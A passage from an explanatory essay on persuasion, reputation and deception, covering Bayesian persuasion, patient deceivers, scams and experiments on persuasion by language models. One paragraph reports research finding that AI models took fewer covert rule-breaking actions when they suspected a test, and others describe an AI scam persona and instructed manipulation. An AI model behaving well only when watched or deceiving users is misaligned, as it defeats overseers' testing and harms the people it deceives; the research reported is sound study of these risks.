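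Fréchette and colleagues measured information as the correlation between the ball's colour and an ideal receiver's guess, where 0 means no information and 1 means full information.

| What senders could do | Chance of following the plan | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Lie | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Lie | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Only withhold | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Only withhold | 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
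| Only withhold | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment had opposite effects in the two groups, as the theory predicts, but the effects were smaller than predicted. Many senders seemed not to understand how commitment could help them. When senders could lie and had 80% commitment, 46% of their strategies were close to the one the theory predicts. In another 30%, the sender planned from the start to say "red" whatever the colour, which gave the receiver no information. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness.

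Receivers didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but most guessed red once the evidence passed a threshold, which varied from person to person. With these receivers, senders would have earned the most by revealing somewhat more than the theory recommends for an ideal receiver, as the prosecutor does when he doesn't know which judge he faces. They would still have earned more by revealing part of the truth than all of it, so the central result holds with imperfect listeners, although many senders failed to take advantage of it.

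### When the prior or the plan is uncertain

The prosecutor must also know what the judge believes at the start. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an experienced judge knows how common guilt is but an inexperienced prosecutor doesn't. Suppose the prosecutor assumes that 30% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 25%. Out of every 100 defendants, his usual plan incriminates all 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at 44% and acquits them all. If the true figure is 35%, the same plan gets 63% of defendants convicted, when a better one would have got 70%. Researchers who study robust persuasion look for plans that still work reasonably well when the speaker is wrong about such things.

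The two sides may also start with different beliefs, a case Alonso and Câmara study in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If the judge thinks 20% of defendants are guilty, she will convict only if the test incriminates at most a quarter of the innocent. The prosecutor then has to use a more accurate test, even if he is right that 30% are guilty.

So far the judge has known exactly how often the test incriminates innocent people, but in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the listener has to estimate the plan from past results. If the plan leaves the judge only just willing to convict, a few extra false matches among the cases she has seen could make her stop convicting. The prosecutor would again do better to leave a margin by incriminating fewer innocent people.

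### A second speaker

The outcome changes if the defence can order tests too. The blood test incriminates 60 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Suppose the defence then orders a test that proves the guilt of just one of them and reveals nothing else. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty, or 49%, so the judge acquits all 59.

The prosecutor would respond with better evidence. As long as the judge is unsure, the side she is leaning against can gain from another test. Neither side has a reason to continue once she is certain. Their competition therefore leaves her fully informed, though neither side wanted that, and she convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants.

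This requires that the two sides have directly opposed interests, that both can run any test, and that the judge hears all the results. A second speaker who also wanted convictions would not help the judge, and neither would an opponent who couldn't afford a laboratory.

### Changing what the evidence means

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, everyone agrees on how to interpret a result. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study speakers who can't change the evidence but can offer an interpretation of it. Listeners prefer whichever interpretation makes the known facts more likely, given their prior beliefs.

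Suppose a defendant left town the day after the crime. In truth, 20% of people would have left that day, whether guilty or innocent, so his departure isn't evidence either way. The prosecutor claims that a guilty person would certainly have fled and an innocent one would certainly have stayed. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty, so under the prosecutor's story the departure had a 30% chance of happening, compared with 20% under the true explanation. So she accepts the story and becomes certain that the defendant is guilty.

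A story that changes the judge's mind a lot can't also fit the facts very well. If a story raises the probability of guilt from 30% to *μ*, it can give the evidence a probability of at most 0.3 ÷ *μ*. Conviction requires *μ* to be at least 50%, so a story that leads to conviction can give the evidence a probability of at most 60%. If the true explanation gives the evidence a higher probability than that, no false story can both win her over and get a conviction. Listeners are therefore most vulnerable when the truth involves a lot of chance and so explains the facts poorly.

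Competition helps less here than it does with tests. The defence could claim that anyone would have left town because it was a holiday. That story gives the departure a probability of 100%, so the judge prefers it to the prosecutor's and goes back to a 30% belief in guilt. This would happen even if the departure were good evidence of guilt. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competing persuaders tend to neutralise the data, because the stories that fit it best barely change beliefs.

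In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into what the listener would gain from learning the true interpretation and the effect of the speaker's framing. Framing can only reduce the value of her decisions, so this listener, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, can end up worse off than if she had heard nothing. Her mistake is to ignore how plausible a story was before the speaker fitted it to the facts. Checking plausibility offers some protection, because she probably knows that innocent people sometimes leave town. A speaker who knew her beliefs could avoid stories she would reject. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several listeners does better if he can send each one a private, tailored message.

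In *Tailored Stories*, Aina considers a speaker who offers interpretations before he knows what the listener will see. A politician might tell his supporters before an election that a victory will prove his popularity and a defeat will prove that his opponents rigged the count. If they accept whichever story fits the result, either outcome makes them surer that he is the rightful winner. That can't happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule with one fixed interpretation, because her possible posteriors must average to her prior. A listener who notices that every result would make her more confident therefore has good reason to distrust the stories.

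### Language models as senders

Researchers have begun to use this theory to study persuasion by language models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims from 475 debates and similar sources. The listener was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which rated its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved that rating by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it by 1.04 points over three rounds and GPT-4o by 0.62, though all three persuaders are now old models.

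Cheng and You also trained a very small model to persuade by rewarding it according to the listener's final position. Its effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Its effect on Mistral 7B, a model it had not practised on, also rose, from 1.34 to 1.67, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one listener. But the reward did not depend on whether its arguments were true.

These results probably don't show the prosecutor's kind of persuasion, because the senders wrote arguments without committing themselves to a plan that the listener could see. The shifts are also suspiciously large. A speaker can't expect to move a rational listener's beliefs in his favour on average, but he can move her actions that way by pushing her just past the point where she changes her answer. If the seven answers mark equal steps in belief, this can raise her average answer by less than one point.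 DeepSeek-R1 raised it by 1.27 points, so either the claims deserved more belief than the listener had given them or the listener was too easily persuaded. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations and concluded that the listener's changes of position were mostly reasonable, though they acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) casts one model as the prosecutor and instructs the listening model to follow Bayes' rule, which it may not do. *Information Bargaining* tested five models on 62 persuasion problems with known solutions, and only two, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory well enough to use in its main experiments. Human listeners depart from the theory in their own ways, and a speaker would have to predict those departures too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model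 Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tries to make language models better at imitating people in these games.

A chatbot also has to tell the listener its plan. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) puts the plan in the listening model's instructions, so the listener has no reason to doubt the plan. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model explains its plan during the conversation, but nothing commits it to the plan beforehand.

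Such an explanation is only a claim, and a listener who believes a false one is in the same position as the used-car buyer who underestimated how often sellers lie. Applying Bayes' rule carefully won't correct her mistake. She can't tell from a single recommendation whether the chatbot is following the plan it described. She would need to know how many of its past recommendations turned out to be bad.

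## Earning trust to exploit it later

The results of a speaker's past recommendations are better evidence of her honesty than anything she says about herself. But a good record is evidence only if a dishonest speaker would probably have had a worse one.

Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that a new adviser is honest, and assumes that dishonest advisers lie 20% of the time. He checks ten of her statements, and all are true. An honest adviser would always produce that record, while a dishonest one would produce it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). By Bayes' rule, he should now think it about 90% likely that she is honest (1 ÷ 1.11).

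A more patient deceiver would have told the truth all ten times. A strategic deceiver tells the truth until he has more to gain by deceiving. If the listener knew that every dishonest adviser was waiting for a better opportunity, he would learn nothing from ten true statements, and his trust would stay at 50%. The table shows how much the listener's trust depends on what he assumes about dishonest advisers.

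| What dishonest advisers do | Trust after 10 true statements | After 20 | Highest it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lie 20% of the time | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Half lie 20% of the time, half wait | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| All wait | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, 20 true statements are enough to rule out nearly all the careless liars, but no number of true statements will distinguish the patient liars from honest advisers.

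Tracking speakers' past accuracy is still very useful against those who don't plan ahead. In *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge*, Pozzi simulated groups whose members could find things out for themselves or copy each other. In stable groups of 100, 24% of beliefs were accurate at the end if members came to rely on accurate and inaccurate sources alike, compared with 85% if they came to rely only on sources that had been right. But each member's reliability was fixed, so none could behave well for a while to gain influence.

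### Friends and enemies

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed when a speaker gains by building a reputation and when she gains by exploiting it. In his model, which *Honestly Dishonest* summarises, a speaker advises the same listener a fixed number of times. She is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the listener doesn't know which. Even an enemy may tell the truth to look like a friend.

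A two-round game shows how this works. An adviser gives an investor two tips. Following the first earns the investor £1,000 if it is good and loses him £1,000 if it is bad. The second works the same way with £10,000. Of every 100 advisers, 40 are friends, who always give good tips, and 60 are enemies, who gain whatever the investor loses and lose whatever he gains.

In the second round, an enemy has no later round to prepare for, so she gives a bad tip. If every enemy also gave a bad first tip, a good one would prove that the adviser was a friend, and the investor would follow her second tip. An enemy could then sacrifice £1,000 on a good first tip and make £10,000 on the second. But if every enemy did that, the investor couldn't use the first tip to tell friends from enemies. Only 40% of second tips would be good, so the investor would ignore them, and the enemies would have wasted their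 £1,000.

At equilibrium, 40 of the 60 enemies give a good first tip, as do all 40 friends. An investor who gets a good first tip therefore thinks it 50% likely that the adviser is a friend, and expects to do equally well whether he follows the second tip or ignores it. He follows it one time in five. At that rate, an enemy also does equally well on average whether her first tip is good or bad. A good first tip costs her £1,000 and then earns her £2,000 on average, which leaves her with the same £1,000 she would have made from a bad one.

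The adviser's concern for her reputation helps the investor in the first round, where 80% of the tips are good although only 40% of advisers are friends. On average, he gains £600 by following the first tip but nothing on the second, where ten times as much is at stake.

### Mistakes as cover

In Sobel's model, a single bad tip exposes an enemy, because friends never make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to speakers whose information is good but imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Even honest insiders are sometimes wrong, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove that an insider lied. Benabou and Laroque found that opportunists can use this to manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

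Suppose an honest forecaster is right 80% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses one forecast in four, so that she can profit when the market believes her. She is still right 65% of the time. If an investor is 90% sure that a forecaster is honest, one wrong forecast should lower his confidence only to 84%, and three correct ones will bring it back to 91%. If she keeps reversing a quarter of her forecasts, it will take about 36 forecasts, on average, for his confidence to fall from 90% to 50%. She can keep his trust longer by lying less often when he seems suspicious.

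Benabou and Laroque conclude that where honesty is hard to verify, the law may need to restrict insiders' trading. An insider who can't trade has little to gain by reversing a forecast.

Listeners who watch for bias can also make honest speakers less truthful. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but might look biased. A financial adviser, for example, may believe a share is a good investment. Biased advisers who need to get rid of unwanted shares recommend them more often than honest advisers do, so recommending the share makes the investor trust her less, even if the share later does well. If she cares enough about influencing his future decisions, she may advise him against a share she would buy herself. In the extreme case, neither kind of adviser conveys any information.

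### When betrayal pays

Many relationships have no fixed last round. Suppose that telling the truth is worth *v* to a speaker in each round, and that she values each round at *d* times the one before. The discount factor *d* is below 1 because she would rather be paid now, and because the relationship might end. If she is always truthful, she can expect

*v* + *dv* + *d*²*v* + … = *v* / (1 − *d*)

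If she lies, she gains *G* once and the listener never believes her again. Betrayal therefore pays when

*G* > *v* / (1 − *d*)

If *v* is 1 and *d* is 0.95, the limit is 20. Suppose a bookkeeper's job is worth £1,000 a month more to her than the next best one she could get, and her monthly discount factor is 0.95. If losing the job is the only penalty, she gains by stealing only if she takes more than £20,000. With a discount factor of 0.5, perhaps because her employer is about to close, her limit would be only £2,000.

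These figures assume that her employer always finds out. If he has only a one-in-four chance of finding out, stealing loses her this month's £1,000 and, on average, a quarter of the £19,000 that her future in the job is worth, which is £4,750. She then gains by stealing any amount above £5,750.

Reputation therefore protects listeners when the stakes are ordinary but fails when a rare, large betrayal becomes possible. The prospect of such a betrayal can also make a deceiver more honest while she waits, so her record may be cleaner than that of a selfish speaker without that prospect. Suppose that *v* is 1 and *d* is 0.95 again, but each round brings a 1% chance of a betrayal worth 200. Being truthful while she waits is then worth about 49, so she will turn down any betrayal that would gain her less. A selfish speaker without that prospect would accept any betrayal worth more than 20.

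### Patience in the laboratory

When people play a cooperative game repeatedly in experiments, many cooperate until near the end and then stop. Economists call this the endgame effect. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested a situation closer to Sobel's theory, in which the same sender and receiver played 20 rounds together and one round mattered much more than the others. Some senders gained by misleading the receiver.

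About a quarter of the time, these senders told the truth until the key round and then lied. This earned them more than any other strategy that Ettinger and Jehiel observed, so most would-be deceivers were too impatient. Most receivers took no special care in the key round if they hadn't yet caught the sender in a lie.

According to Ettinger and Jehiel, the results fit a model in which three quarters of people reason coarsely. Someone who reasons this way judges a sender by her average behavior, without asking whether the current round gives her a new reason to lie. A sender who lies only in the key round is truthful 95% of the time, so her average makes her seem trustworthy even in the round when she lies.

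People also tend to check too early. Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people play a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust a partner who can then reward or exploit that trust. When it cost money to see what the partner had done, players looked mainly in the early rounds. They trusted their partners as much as players who saw everything did, and their partners got a larger share of the gains. Early checks catch careless cheats, but a strategic deceiver has an incentive to behave well until the checks stop.

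### A fraud that paid its customers

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, sent his clients statements showing steady profits for many years and paid them promptly when they asked for their money. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying them out of other clients' deposits. It collapsed in December 2008, when clients who needed cash in the financial crisis asked for about $7 billion. His clients had lost around $17 billion of the money they had deposited.

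Madoff's record of payments was genuine, but it was weak evidence of honesty. A Ponzi scheme also pays promptly for as long as it can, because a single refusal could lead all its clients to ask for their money at once. Prompt payment helped a client rule out a careless thief, but not a Ponzi scheme.

Madoff's reported profits were more revealing, because they were too steady. An honest fund using the strategy he claimed to use would have had more bad months. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, explained this to American regulators years before the collapse. They examined Madoff's business several times but never confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place.

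Madoff only partly matches Sobel's enemy, because he was lying in his account statements long before his scheme collapsed. He was reliable only about what clients could easily check, and they took this as evidence that he was reliable about the rest.

### Machines that build trust

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend a stranger online and later persuade them to put money into a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers, and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Workers first send large numbers of messages to find promising targets, then spend weeks or months on friendly conversation. Senior criminals take over when it is time to ask for money. They often let the victim withdraw some early "profits" to convince them that the platform works. The criminals still come out ahead if a $200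 payout earns enough trust to bring in $20,000.

The workers drop people who keep expressing doubts. Vigilance therefore protects a sceptical target, but it also leaves the criminals more time for people who are less likely to catch them.

In one scam operation, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. To test whether a language model could also win trust, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat by text with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human. One was a person trained for six hours in the scammers' methods, and the other was software built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The software added typing errors and delays, kept summaries of earlier conversations, and got back in touch after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

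Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished. They rated the model higher than the person on emotional trust, feeling connected, and the overall trust score (*p* = 0.007). They also rated it higher on reliability and on a scale of online trust, but those differences were not statistically significant. The model persuaded ten of them (46%) to install its app, and the person persuaded four (18%).

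The result for trust is stronger than the result for compliance. With so few people, chance would produce a gap of ten to four between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps. The person also recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful. The human partners were university recruits who did this as part of their regular work, and experienced criminals might have done better. Volunteers sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages, so its main advantage may have been that it was always attentive.

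When the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed real differences and explained them away, though Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight. Some had suspected the model during the week, and one believed its denial because it wrote that it was typing between work projects.

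Software filters had the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 conversations imitating the trust-building stage of the scam and ran three commercial filters on them. None of the filters identified any of the conversations as a scam. The filters look for harmful messages, but a scammer who is building trust sends kind messages, as a friend would.

Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. If models become cheaper, scammers will be able to wait longer for smaller sums. Suppose one target in 50 pays. If the conversation costs £300 per target, the scammer needs £15,000 from each victim to break even. Cutting that cost to £30 lowers the sum to £1,500, so he can profit from deceiving many more people. The operator of a software persona also loses little by betraying someone, because he can give the persona a new name the next day.

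### Limiting what trust exposes

A listener can limit what he loses if his trust is misplaced. The bookkeeper's employer could let her pay bills of up to £5,000 alone and require a second signature above that. This keeps the gain from any one theft below her limit of £20,000, and just below the £5,750 that would tempt her if he caught only one theft in four. But the cap has to fall as her future in the job becomes less valuable to her, so one that was safe last year may be too high in the month before she retires. Some decisions also can't be divided into smaller ones, such as whether to let a surgeon operate.

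Many people limit how much they risk on someone new and raise the limit as trust grows. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found a reason for this in a model where the listener, rather than the speaker, may be biased. For example, a manufacturer tells a retailer about demand, and the retailer may use the information to set prices the manufacturer dislikes. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and increases them. The larger stakes ahead give a biased retailer a reason to behave well now, but that reason disappears at the last and largest stake. A sudden jump in stakes is especially risky. If someone trusts a stranger with £10 a month for a year and then with £10,000, a deceiver has a reason to behave well for the year and then take the £10,000.

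Another defence is to hide from the speaker which occasion matters. Suppose an investigator asks an informant 50 questions, and lying on one of them would gain the informant 100. If being believed is worth 20 to him in the long run and he knows which question it is, he will lie. If he can't tell, lying on any one question gains him only 2 on average, so he does better to tell the truth throughout. But speakers often know better than listeners what is important. An informant may guess which question matters from how carefully the investigator words it, and some decisions, such as whether to invest one's life savings, are too obviously important to disguise.

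Developers who test AI systems face the same problem. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere only if the system can't tell that it is being tested, or would behave the same way if it could. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported in 2025 that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed this than when they didn't. Training could teach a model to behave better in situations that look like tests without giving it any long-term plan, so this result doesn't show that the models were building trust in order to exploit it. Either way, a clean test record overstates how well such a model will behave in use. More realistic tests help, but the better a model is at spotting small differences, the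 more realistic its tests need to be.

When a listener can neither cap the stakes nor hide them, he can check a large claim separately, however good the speaker's record is. An investor who is 99% sure of his adviser, and would lose £50,000 if he were wrong, still has an expected loss of £500. A £100 check that would expose most frauds is therefore worth paying for. The check must be one a fraud would fail. Withdrawing a small sum from a romance-baiting platform isn't enough, because the criminals expect victims to try it and have the money ready.

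## How persuasive AI speakers are in experiments

Checking each important claim separately is harder when a speaker makes dozens of them in a quarter of an hour. Language models made claims at that rate in a contest with expert human persuaders, and the models were more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

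### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or a language model, and rated their support again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The researchers told the persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to argue by providing information.

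The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched and practised beforehand, and competed for £1,000 bonuses, but the models still beat them by 6 points. In the second experiment, debaters also had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have said at key moments. The researchers limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The last column of the table shows how far each speaker fell short of the unrestricted models, which moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation.

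| Speaker | Words per message | Delay before replying | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

When restricted to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI speakers, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between people and machines. Because the restriction changed both speed and length, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

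Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. The models' lead over those conversations was also 6 points, so the humans did not do better by relying less on facts.

Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, were 5.9 points less persuasive than the models. In the fourth experiment, canvassers had a more familiar task, raising money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

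That is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The ratio compares increases over the control group, not total donations. It is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of about 15p between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is much more certain.

The format probably favored the models, because human persuaders had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't start writing until their partner had replied. They were also talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a friend or a doctor might do better with someone who already trusts them.

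### What makes a model more persuasive

Earlier experiments had linked persuasion to the amount of information a model provides. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues and analysed 76,977 responses from British adults. On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points. A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The table shows how much various changes added to persuasiveness.

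| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers trained another model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the listener saw the one predicted to change their opinion most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, which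 made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with little computing power could therefore build a persuasive model without the safeguards of a commercial one.

No method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The researchers gave models the listener's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in some tests also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. A speaker who knew a listener well would have far more information than this.

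Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average in the study was 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

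Falsehoods don't seem to explain why these models were persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones. Most political positions have plenty of true points in their favour, but conspiracy theories have few, which may be why GPT-4o argued for them much less effectively when it had to tell the truth.

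### Moving voters

AI models can also shift voters' opinions about candidates, which might be harder to change than opinions about policies because voters have often held them for years. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand, randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates (*Nature*, December 2025). In all three countries, a short conversation moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. In the American experiment, before the 2024 presidential election, this happened both to Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump model and to Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris model.

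Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. Relevant facts and evidence again seemed to be what persuaded people. The voters knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which should have made it easy to be vigilant about its motives, but they were persuaded anyway. Nature Asia also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between political sides even when told to be truthful. A voter can't correct for that by assuming that both sides are equally biased.

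### Do manipulative tactics work?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics make a model more persuasive. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The others discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly trying to steer them. In half of these conversations, the researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. In the other half, the model had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive.

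In the policy conversations, the first model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed people's opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the manipulative instructions made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but no more likely to reverse one or to stake money on it. On supplements, the instructions made people more likely to reverse their preference. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused these differences.

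Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it disparaged another group or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model might have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, the policy results suggest that crude pressure adds little to a well-informed argument, perhaps because people notice the pressure.

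The model's success also depended on the subject. Compared with the cards, it was most effective with investments and least effective with supplements. This difference may be partly because the supplement cards were focus-group reviews, which were unusually persuasive. On most measures, people in India also responded differently from people in Britain and the United States, so results from one country may not reliably predict how listeners elsewhere will react.

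### Good reasons or too many claims

These results partly support Mercier and Sperber, who would expect people to respond to reasons. Facts persuaded people more than stories or moral appeals did. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and shortened their messages, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the model understood them fell by only about 7. People were apparently responding mainly to what the models told them, not to a feeling of rapport.

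But participants were very poor at telling which claims were true. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought that partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Participants may have judged correctly that the claims would support the conclusion if true, then accepted them without checking, much as people did when models invented evidence for conspiracy theories.

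Listeners had little time to check the claims. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, they got a new one about every 23 seconds, and they also had to read and write in that time. In DeepMind's policy studies, they couldn't look anything up either, because the rules barred them from leaving the browser window.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Their data don't show which is right. This matters for vigilance because in the first two cases listeners are weighing the reasons, though some may be false, while in the third they are relying on a cue that is less informative when the speaker is a machine.

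Suppose a human advocate can come up with ten good-sounding points for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Hearing ten points should triple the odds that a claim is true, so a listener who starts at 50% should move to 75%. Now suppose a language model can produce ten such points for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The same list should move him only to 51%. If he treats the model like a human advocate, he will give its list far too much weight and move to 75% anyway.

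The election results are also hard to explain by careful weighing alone. Like the prosecutor's judge, a voter who reasons well shouldn't, on average, move towards the candidate a model argues for. But voters of both parties did. They may have known too little about the candidate they opposed, in which case the models filled a gap in their knowledge. Otherwise, they gave one-sided evidence too much weight.

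An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Everyone would receive the same 37 claims, some of them false, but only some people would have a day to look them up before giving their opinion. If models persuade by making claims faster than people can check them, the extra day should make the claims much less persuasive, especially when many are false. If people are mostly responding to sound reasons, the extra day should make little difference.

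### Arguing back

Listeners also check a claim by arguing with it, and they seem to do this less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening with a language model that argued against their initial position. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

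People in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance, so Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in trying to persuade it. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason best when they are trying to convince someone, this is a harmful mistake. A listener who looks for objections to use against the speaker also discovers which of her claims are weak, and he loses that check on his own beliefs when he stops trying to convince her.

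This effect can't easily explain why the models beat the debaters, because nobody told those participants who their partner was. But it complicates the result for restricted models. Slower, shorter messages also made the models seem more human, by 7.5 points, so some participants may have argued back more. The models may have lost part of their advantage because of this as well as because they made fewer claims.

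Arguing back may not always be enough to expose a language model's mistakes. An MIT Sloan article describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who questioned a model's advice on a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly it defended its original answer. Someone who expects a speaker who is wrong to back down when questioned could take this persistence as a sign that the model is right. The article recommends that employees check a model's answers outside the chat.

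### From the experiment to ordinary life

Most of the effect on opinions fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when participants got a new £1 bonus. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

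A persuasive effect can fade even when people weighed the arguments carefully, because they forget good arguments and hear new ones from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that poorly examined beliefs tend to fade faster, so if the models had persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them, their effect might have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. It didn't, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is imprecise.

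Simon argues that it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. The researchers got people's attention by paying them to take part, and few would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot. Participants could leave after two turns and usually stayed for about six, but they had already agreed to a study, and some of them returned for several more conversations.

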